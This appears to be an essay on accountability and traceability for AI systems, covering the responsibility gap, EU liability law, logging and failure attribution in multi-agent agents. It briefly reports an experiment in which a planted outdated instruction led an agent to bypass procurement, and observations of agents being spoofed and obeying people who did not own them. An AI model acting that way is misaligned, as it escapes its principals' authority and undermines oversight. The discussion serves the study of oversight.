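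Suppose the student whose extension request the mail assistant refused appeals to the university's examinations board. The professor is the actor and the board is the forum. She has to explain to the board why the refusal went out. The board can ask why she let software answer a student in an emergency, and it can judge that she was wrong to do so. If it then overturns the refusal, that is a consequence in Bovens's sense, since he includes a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions.

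Many practices described as accountability lack one of these parts. A developer that publishes a long safety report is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular forum can question it. A company that asks users for their views before a launch is consulting them, whereas accountability concerns what the company has already done. Bovens also insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but are still good at securing redress. Having to explain oneself in front of television cameras may be a sufficient consequence.

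The assistant cannot be the accountable actor because it has no duty to explain the refusal and nothing to lose, even though it could generate a fluent explanation.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply Bovens's definition to machine learning. They say that any accountability arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In their view, the accountable actor need not have caused the harm, and may be someone with the money to pay for it, a senior position or the ability to explain what happened. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, requires the actor to have either caused the outcome or been morally at fault for it. Both views allow a manager to be held accountable for a mistake by staff, but Kroll's excludes a party chosen only for its money. Kroll seems right about this,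 since an insurer can pay for a crash without being able to explain it.

### Cause, blame and liability

Causing harm is the easiest of these conditions to meet. Both the assistant and the professor's earlier refusals, which it used as precedents, caused the student to be refused. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the harm but had no intentions.

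Moral responsibility requires more. Holding someone morally responsible means thinking that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that they deserve reactions such as gratitude, resentment or censure. Blame is narrower, because it requires a fault that contributed to the harm. The professor is morally responsible for letting the assistant handle her mail, but whether she is to blame may depend on what she knew. If the university had assured her that the assistant would pass on any message about an emergency, someone else might be at fault, but she would still owe the student an explanation.

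Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liable parties, who step forward to compensate, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. A company that settles a lawsuit on confidential terms has paid without explaining itself to the public. The examinations board, however, can make the professor explain herself without anyone owing the student money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay leaves out much of what makes responsibility useful.

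### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, and she named four barriers that stop people from answering for harm: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In an article with Cooper and others, she examines how machine learning has changed each barrier.

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose fault a failure was. Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a number in its software became too large for the format used to store it. The active and backup copies of the software both crashed because they were running the same computation, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The faulty routine was meant to keep the rocket balanced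 on the ground and had no use after lift-off. Programmers, designers, test engineers and project managers could each have exposed the problem, but each group concentrated on its own part of the project, and nobody held any individual or team directly responsible.

Machine learning involves more people. One group decides what a model should learn, others collect data and train it, and still others monitor how it behaves in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that many people at another company built. If the professor's assistant ranks rules above care, the cause might lie in the general model, the vendor's adjustments, the university's settings or her own old emails. Cooper and colleagues consider this a solvable technical problem. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh are less hopeful. According to a Jotwell review of their work, they find that often no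 single party can legitimately be held to account for an algorithm's conclusion, although most proposed regulations assume one can.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of programming, for which nobody is to blame. In 1996 this was often just an excuse. It is more plausible now, because a system that learns from statistics will always get some cases wrong. Developers even distrust a model that scores 100%, since it has probably memorised its training data. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detector that is 94% accurate in both testing and use. Its developers can say of any missed tumour that they expected some errors. But the error rate depends partly on human choices, including the decision that 94% was good enough for release.

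People also use the computer as a scapegoat. When critics found bias in a risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe, the company replied that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict and that the tool was unbiased under one of them. The definitions do conflict, but people are responsible for choosing which one the tool satisfies. The order of a tumour-detection model's training examples can also noticeably affect its performance, and developers may be tempted to blame a missed tumour on this randomness when somebody could have tested for it.

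Ownership without liability is the barrier to accountability that companies create deliberately. They claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers of AI systems now refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy, and that manufacturers shift blame to users, as Tesla has done after accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

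These barriers can weaken. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists traced unfair discrimination by algorithms to biased data and set about correcting it, rather than dismissing it as just another bug or a regrettable property of statistics. These researchers also came to expect others to do the same.

### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to identify the people at fault or let them avoid answering for what they did. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is at fault for what some machines do.

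Matthias starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Someone has control only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Matthias applies this even to candles. A person who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users do not expect candles to explode.

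No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. In a neural network, what the system has learned is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns while in use has to try things out, so its designer must permit errors. Its behaviour also comes to depend on surroundings that the designer never sees.

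Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Another example is a future version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that discovers that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the galloping, and the parents may have had no way to expect it. If responsibility requires control and neither of them had it, nobody is responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap. In his view, good statistics do not help, because a manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run close to their best and still be unable to predict what a particular lift will do on a particular morning.

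Some of Matthias's argument fits current systems less well. A mail assistant built on a language model usually does not change its weights while it works, although it may store notes about its user. Its developer decides when to update the model, and so has more control than Matthias's lift manufacturer. But his argument is still plausible, because nobody at the company can foresee each message the assistant will write.

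### Whether anyone is left to answer

A natural reply is that people are responsible for putting the machine into use. Nobody could have predicted that Aibo would hit this child on this day, but a manufacturer could surely predict that a fast machine experimenting with its own movements might knock somebody over. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, describe two standards. A person is culpable only if they acted freely and with actual knowledge of the particular facts, but is negligent if they caused damage they could reasonably have foreseen and avoided. By these standards, the manufacturer in Matthias's example is not culpable but may well be negligent.

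Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes. He says the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He makes a similar point about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would be no use, because nobody would need the software if an expert were available.

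This defence works only if there was no reasonable alternative. The professor could have had the assistant write drafts for her to approve, so in her case the gap mostly closes. It remains open where the people involved tested the system, gave warnings and had good reason to use it, but it still did harm. Such a case, however, looks much like an ordinary accident. Matthias himself says that if a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society shares the cost. Accidents with learning machines may differ in being more frequent and in resulting from something that looks like a decision.

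Another reply is that the organisation is responsible even if none of its members is. Kroll notes that the European Space Agency was certainly responsible for the Ariane 5 failure, and that it changed its engineering practices considerably afterwards. Courts often treat companies this way, leaving them to work out internally which individuals were at fault. Companies can also decide beforehand which manager will answer for the whole project. This is a good answer to the problem of many hands but only a partial answer to Matthias, because a company cannot predict a learning machine's next action any better than its engineers can. It does have more control than they do over testing, release and withdrawal. In 2023, The Irish Times reported that Matthias thought closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

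Matthias also suggests that society as a whole chooses to use risky technology when it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. That choice may justify sharing the costs through taxes or insurance, but it is a poor basis for accountability, because a whole society has no forum to answer to and includes the injured child's parents.

People can also take responsibility in advance. The theatre that promised to replace lost coats knew its robots might lose some and made the promise freely, so holding it to the promise is not unjust, even if it could not predict what the robots would do. This respects Matthias's principle, because the theatre had control when it made the promise. The promise determines who must compensate the visitor, but it does not make the theatre blameworthy for every lost coat. It also covers only those who were offered it, and a passer-by injured by a delivery drone has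 usually been promised nothing.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can have a duty to answer for something without having promised to. He adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but most people would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that he owes the child's parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. The answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", together with an assurance that he took care and an acknowledgement of what happened. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of his. Kiener replies that when someone fails to achieve what a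 duty was for, it becomes a duty to do the next best thing, which here includes giving an answer.

When an autonomous vehicle replaces the driver, Kiener finds many people in a position similar to the driver's: the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it, the compliance officers, the designers of the warning display and the person using the vehicle. So he thinks there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, though he admits that an abundance is hard to deal with in practice.

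Kiener's argument is persuasive about the lorry driver but less so about the compliance officer, whose part in causing the crash is much harder to establish. It also concerns a weaker kind of responsibility than Matthias had in mind. Matthias feared that people would take the blame for things they could not control, whereas Kiener's driver takes no blame. What Kiener describes is accountability in Bovens's sense only if a forum can judge the answers and act on them. Without such a forum, a grieving family could hear from twenty people who had all done their best, and nobody would be obliged to change the braking software.

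Matthias and Kiener can both be right, because one kind of responsibility can be missing while others remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four gaps. Matthias describes the culpability gap, where nobody can legitimately be blamed. The other three concern people's ability to explain their conduct to one another, public bodies' ability to explain theirs to citizens, and the willingness of those who build and use AI to accept a duty to prevent harm. Better procedures could narrow these three gaps even if some accidents are still nobody's fault.

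### Blame for the nearest human

In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. Kroll, citing Madeleine Clare Elish, notes that people often blame accidents in autonomous systems on "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator may absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a command to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and official accounts gave operator error a large part in what followed.

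Suppose the university responds to the student's complaint by appointing a secretary to approve the assistant's letters, 300 a day. The next time the assistant turns away a student in an emergency, the secretary's name will be on the approval. The university can then discipline the secretary, who had perhaps a minute for each letter and no access to the professor's reasons.

This arrangement formally satisfies Bovens's definition, since it has an actor, a forum, questions and consequences, but it fails Matthias's test. That test is worth keeping even if one doubts that responsibility gaps are common, because without some requirement of control, blaming the secretary would not be unfair. The arrangement also does little for future students, because disciplining the secretary gives the vendor no reason to improve the assistant. Accountability therefore makes the system more trustworthy only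 when those held accountable can change the system or stop using it.

The person nearest to the machine does sometimes deserve the blame. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) cites experiments in which people blamed judges more for sentencing mistakes if the judges had used AI advice. A judge who can ignore the advice has far more control than the secretary, and may have given up some of the independence the job requires by relying on it.

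### How liability law finds someone to pay

Courts have to decide who pays, and they can often do so without settling the philosophical dispute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death, and it said that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, set out elsewhere on its website, did not allow claims after travel, so it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot provided. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to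 make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal could hold the airline liable without asking who built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer, because the airline had put the chatbot in front of customers and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The decision does not bind other courts, and the mistake was easy to prove because the correct policy was on the same website. A claimant who has to show what went wrong inside a neural network, and that somebody was careless, faces a much harder task.

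The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with the harder claims, those that depend on somebody's fault. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, when it was trying to reduce regulation. These claims therefore remain largely a matter for national law.

The European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms to which many people contribute. It moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm, who then have a reason to take more care.

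Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software, including cloud services, now counts as a product, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to claim against the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, failing those, the company that warehouses and ships the product. Distributors and online platforms can also become liable, typically if they fail to identify a responsible party in the EU. According to Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?*, the aim is that consumers can always find at least one party to pursue, however complicated the supply chain.

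The directive also covers products that change after sale. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from software or updates under its control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product remains under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can still supply updates. This differs from Matthias's idea of control as the ability to predict what a machine will do, because the directive requires only the ability to change the machine, which is much easier for a software company to meet.

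Under these rules, if the galloping robot dog injured a child, the parents could claim from the manufacturer without showing that anyone should have foreseen the galloping. They would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that countries may depart from this rule, and that Finland will continue to exclude this defence while Germany keeps it. An injury that nobody could have foreseen might therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

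The rules on evidence make liability more like accountability. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. In Germany, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the company may even have to compile documents that do not yet exist, and if the company refuses, courts will presume the product was defective. The German parliament extended the duty of disclosure to third parties such as suppliers and software providers, but their refusal does not trigger the presumption. A court with these powers is a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question the company as well as make it pay. Questioning is of little use, however, if nobody kept records of what the system did.

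EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and not all are ready. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia finished nearly four months early, and Germany published its act on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported the same day that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. An injured person generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive that their country has failed to implement, so protection may differ across the EU for some time. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a similar proposal to treat software and AI as products.

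Even where the new rules are in force, they cover only death and injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. The executive who missed a meeting because of the lift would probably get nothing. Neither would the student, unless the refusal had caused her a medically recognised illness. She would have to rely on the university's appeals procedure, where the board could reverse the decision and ask the professor, who had neither written nor read the letter, to explain it.

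## Traceability: following a decision back to a responsible party

To explain the refusal to the examinations board, the professor must find out what her assistant did. The evidence, if anyone kept it, is in computer systems that belong to the university and the vendor.

Writers on AI use "traceability" in two senses. Some mean a record from which an investigator can reconstruct a decision. Others mean that someone involved in designing or using the system understood what it could do and knew they would have to answer for it.

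### A record of the decision

As Kroll explains, engineers usually try to settle correctness in advance by writing down the requirements for a bridge or a rocket controller, building to them and verifying the result. This works badly where people dispute the rule or have to interpret it, which is where AI is most attractive. Nobody could have given the vendor a complete rule for when a family emergency outweighs a deadline. The alternative is to keep records and let somebody review decisions afterwards.

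Kroll's later paper, *Outlining Traceability* (2021), requires these records to establish how the system worked and also how and why its makers created it, so that a reader can see why it behaves as it does. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, similarly distinguish records from a system and records about it. A log of the student's email and the assistant's reply is a record from the system, while a memo on why the vendor made the assistant treat old emails as precedents is a record about it. With only the log, the board could see that the assistant had followed earlier refusals, but not why the vendor had made it do so.

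Official definitions of traceability differ on whether the record must identify a responsible party. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) quotes the European Commission's expert group, which defines traceability as the ability to keep track of a system's data, development and deployment. A record could meet that definition without naming a responsible person. The American standards institute NIST goes further, in a passage quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), and wants security-relevant actions to be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". Even such a record cannot settle whether the action was justified, which remains for the board to decide.

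### A person who understands the system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use "tracing" in the other sense. To explain what it takes for humans to stay in control of autonomous weapons, they started from a familiar idea about responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving.

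They extend this idea to chains of people and machines. A system meets their tracing condition if at least one human who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it satisfies two requirements. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects because of their role. (Their account of control has another condition, "tracking", which concerns whether the system responds to human moral reasons.)

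Traceability can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon's abilities because they lack training. No one person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

The mail assistant could have the same problem. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that it gives too much weight to precedent, but they think professors read its drafts. Suppose also that the professor accepts responsibility for her mail, but she thinks the assistant will hold back any message about an emergency. If the university has logged everything, the board can reconstruct the refusal in full and still find nobody who meets the tracing condition.

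Conversely, a lecturer who writes her own mail program may have tested it on awkward cases, know that it sometimes turns away the wrong people, and accept that students will blame her when it does. If the program deletes its working files every night, she meets the tracing condition but cannot say why it refused a particular student. She can apologise and grant the extension, but may not be able to prevent the next mistake.

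The phrase "in a position to understand" makes the condition hard to apply. The inquiry into the Ariane 5 failure found that the decision to leave the faulty routine running after lift-off "was not analysed or fully understood". A competent team could have understood the risk, so the decision meets the condition on a loose reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more. They say people along the chain must be able and motivated to prevent harm, and they suggest new systems of training and licensing for users.

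They also give the people at both ends of the chain something to do in advance. A pilot should check before a flight that the collision-avoidance system will let him do what he should, and its designers should make that check reasonably easy. Likewise, the professor should have tried some difficult requests on her assistant before she went away, and the vendor should have given her a safe way to do so. Such a check might have prevented the refusal, which a log could not have done.

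### Tracing the refusal

Suppose the board now tries to follow the refusal back to its source. It would need a record at each step.

| Step | Record needed | Where the trail tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The letter as sent, with the time and the sending account | The letter looks as if the professor wrote it |
| Model version | The exact model and settings in use that day | The vendor has since changed the model but kept the product's name |
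| Instructions and data | Everything the model received, including its standing instructions and the old emails it retrieved | The log contains only outputs |
| Permissions | What the assistant could send unsupervised on that day, and who allowed it | The system stores only the current settings |
| Approval | Who reviewed the letter, for how long and with what information | The log shows a click but not whether anyone read the letter |
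| Deployer | Which university office chose the assistant and its default settings | Departments bought it separately and no office is in charge of it |
| Developer | Contracts and version numbers that connect the vendor to the maker of the underlying model | Neither company can see the other's records |

The student already has the letter, but if the assistant does not mark its messages, she may never learn that software wrote it. In that case, she won't begin tracing the decision back to whoever is responsible.

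The board cannot recover the missing records by running the assistant again. A language model can give different answers to the same message, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. If the board asked the assistant why it refused, it would generate a new explanation, which might have little to do with the actual cause of the refusal.

An AI system's instructions and data often explain its decision. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), researchers planted an outdated line in the instruction file of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The line said the ordinary payments office could handle invoices under $50,000, although the company's policy had lowered the limit to $25,000. When asked to pay a $45,000 invoice, the agent bypassed the procurement department. The output alone makes the agent look careless, but an investigator who also has the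 inputs can find the outdated line and then ask who should have updated it.

In the professor's case, the source might be three old emails in which she refused students with much weaker excuses. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failures by teams of AI agents and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the cause from logs of outputs alone, without the inputs.

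Permissions and approvals determine whom the trail leads to. It leads to the professor if she chose to let the assistant answer students unsupervised, and to the university if it had switched this on by default. A record showing only that a secretary clicked "approve" can mislead, because it suggests she had control that she lacked.

### Identifiers and signed authority

An assistant may pass parts of its work to other agents, so that one searches the old mail, another drafts the reply and a third sends it. An investigator then has to know which agent did what, and on whose authority.

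An agent identifier is a unique name for an agent, linked to whoever operates it, but a name alone is easy to copy. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (Alglave, 2026) cites a two-week experiment in which researchers deployed agents and observed identity spoofing and agents obeying people who did not own them.

Signed delegation makes the link harder to fake. The professor's account issues a statement that names the agent, the tasks it may perform and an expiry date, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from her account and that nobody has altered it. When the agent hands a task to another agent, it adds a signed statement granting the same authority or less. A chain of signatures then connects the professor to the agent that sent the letter.

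Alglave warns against the "silent widening" of permissions as agents hand over tasks. An agent that renews a grandmother's passport should not gain permission to collect unrelated information about her. Because language models can fail to follow their instructions, Alglave wants the software around the model to enforce these limits.

A valid signature would show the board that the professor had authorised the assistant to answer students, but not that she knew how it would handle an emergency. Signatures therefore improve the record without ensuring that anyone meets the tracing condition.

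### Finding the step that went wrong

Activity logs list what each agent received, what it produced and which tools it used. They soon become too long for people to read, so researchers have tried using AI systems to find the mistake that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first standard test of this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, all but one of them assembled by an algorithm. The systems had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web or reading files.

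The task is to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replacing agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, gives a new run τ′. The error is decisive if this correction turns failure into success, that is, if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts.

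Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often (53.5%) when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step.

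Later work did better, with fuller logs and newer models.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, algorithm-generated systems in Who&When | 71.2% | 55.2% |
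| Bakish and colleagues, the hand-built system in Who&When | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with complete records of what each agent had received. They made the AI investigator's job easier by giving it the correct answer to each task, so their results are most informative when compared with each other. Adding the missing inputs and background information raised accuracy on steps from 17% to 30.3%.

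Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a new method on Who&When. The method turns a log into a diagram that shows which pieces of work reused earlier ones, and an AI model then follows a visible error back to where it began. On the algorithm-generated systems, Opus-5 found the right step in 46.4% of cases from the raw log and 55.2% with the diagram. GPT-4o had found it in 13.5% of cases from the raw log, so most of the improvement came from the newer model. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers fell within three steps of the right one, but that is a loose standard for logs of at most ten steps.

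Some high scores may have little to do with finding causes. Who&When Pro, a successor described in *ReCast* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers planted one error in a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed, so they know where the error is. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), AI systems now get nearly all the single-agent runs right. But planting an error can leave marks that reveal its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one part of the test, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning to the later steps, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

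It is also unclear whether failures usually have a decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures by customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had given up while success was still possible. Across the tests they examined, a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. People also find long runs difficult. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed almost perfectly about service tasks that averaged 29 steps (0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but less about coding tasks that averaged 120 (0.67). *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions MP-Bench, a newer test that covers failures with ambiguous causes.

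A more basic limit for accountability is that these tools identify a software component, which someone still has to connect to a person or company. They also work only on runs already marked as failures. A wrong answer to a factual question is easy to recognize as a failure, but the refusal counted as one only because the professor would have decided differently.

Finding the decisive step also doesn't settle who deserves blame. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the error and missed it. This rule is sensible for debugging, but applied to people, it would blame the secretary who approves 300 letters a day for missing an error in one of them.

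Zhang and colleagues found their methods more useful for statistics than for single cases. All three methods correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors in the hand-built system. That would help a vendor decide what to repair, but the student wants to know about her own letter.

### Logging and explanation under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education. Under Article 12, such systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers (called "providers" in the Act) and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Developers must also document how they developed and tested the system.

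These records are mainly for companies and regulators. National authorities can demand the logs, but the people a decision affects have no general right to see them. Article 86 instead gives them a right to have the deployer explain clearly what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

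The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Even afterwards, it might not help the student, because the Act's list for education covers uses such as admissions, assessing learning and monitoring exams, and a request for more time does not clearly belong there.

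Data protection law already applies, and may be more useful to her. Williams and colleagues explain that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to know who controls the processing of their data and for what purpose. For some automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller's name may be more useful, because it tells her where to send a complaint.

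### Whether records help users

One objection to this record-keeping is that it serves auditors and not users. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, argue that information makes something transparent only to a particular audience and for a particular purpose. The audience must be able to get and understand the information, and it must be enough for their purpose. An engineer might be able to use the assistant's log to fix a fault without the student being able to tell from it whether the refusal was fair. Hayes and colleagues attribute opacity to secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts may not understand, and giving her the log would remove only the secrecy.

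A reasonable reply is that users need a party they can reach and a way to get mistakes corrected, but do not need to read the records themselves. In Alglave's example, the grandmother should be able to understand how her passport application is progressing, and she should have a practical way to challenge a rejection or correct an error. The passport office should be responsible for the process, and staff should be able to take over by hand if the system fails.

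The reply is convincing for a single complaint. The board can grant the extension without knowing why the assistant refused it, just as the theatre can pay for a lost coat without knowing which robot lost it. But if nobody finds the cause, the assistant may refuse the next student too. A right to complain also helps only those who suspect a mistake, and a student who believes the professor considered and refused her request may accept the answer.

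Somebody therefore has to look for mistakes that nobody reports, and software is not yet good at finding them. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to judge whether customer-service runs had succeeded, and it labelled 99% of them failures. They got better results by measuring how far an agent's internal activity departed from its activity in successful runs. This method ranked a failed run as more suspect than a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For failures in which no tool had reported an error, the figure fell to 62%. They recommend using such a monitor to choose which runs people should review.

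### Privacy and cost

The inputs may be both the most useful part of a log and the most private. When Chen and colleagues withheld only the inputs, accuracy on steps fell from 30% to 19%. The assistant's inputs include the student's account of her family emergency and the professor's old emails to other students. To make the refusal traceable, the university would have to keep copies of all this material and perhaps let the vendor's staff read it.

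The university could lock the full inputs away, open them only after a complaint, and delete them when the time for appeals has passed. This would protect privacy fairly well, but the professor's department, the university and the vendor would have to keep their records for the same length of time. If the vendor deletes its copy after six months and the appeal takes eight, the decision can no longer be fully traced.

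Record-keeping also changes how people work. Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for cases in which an organisation rearranges its activities to produce the records an overseer wants. Their example is software that monitors whether staff come to the office. To document and justify such a system, an employer has to decide exactly what to measure, such as how often people swipe their entry cards. Employees who learn what it measures may then change their behaviour. In a survey of 100 practitioners, they found tensions between internal and external demands for records, and evidence that employees resisted some of the practices. A professor who knows that the university logs every edit to her assistant's instructions might write them more carefully, or might go back to answering awkward messages by telephone.

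Storing text costs little, but analysing it can cost much more. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text. On the hand-built system, the most accurate method Zhang and colleagues tried used about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for the cheapest, and still found the right step in only 12% of cases. Newer models are more accurate, but a university that sends thousands of automated letters a week still has to choose which to investigate, and students' complaints may be its best guide.

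## Whether visible accountability changes trust

Students' complaints can guide the university only if students know that they can complain and where. If every letter from the assistant named the office responsible for it and explained how to appeal, students might trust the assistant more, or they might trust it less because the notice reminded them that it makes mistakes. Many of the people interviewed in Bristol talked as if accountability would affect their trust, but people are often bad at predicting what would change their minds.

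Researchers have mostly studied this with vignette experiments, in which people read and judge randomly assigned versions of a case. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the judgements must come from a difference in the text, but it can be hard to tell which difference in the text was responsible.

### When citizens cannot challenge a decision

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, start from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent, as a homeowner hires a builder to fix a leaking roof. The builder knows more about roofs and may want to save on materials, and the owner sees the finished roof but little of the work. The owner therefore needs a way to check on the builder and penalize bad work.

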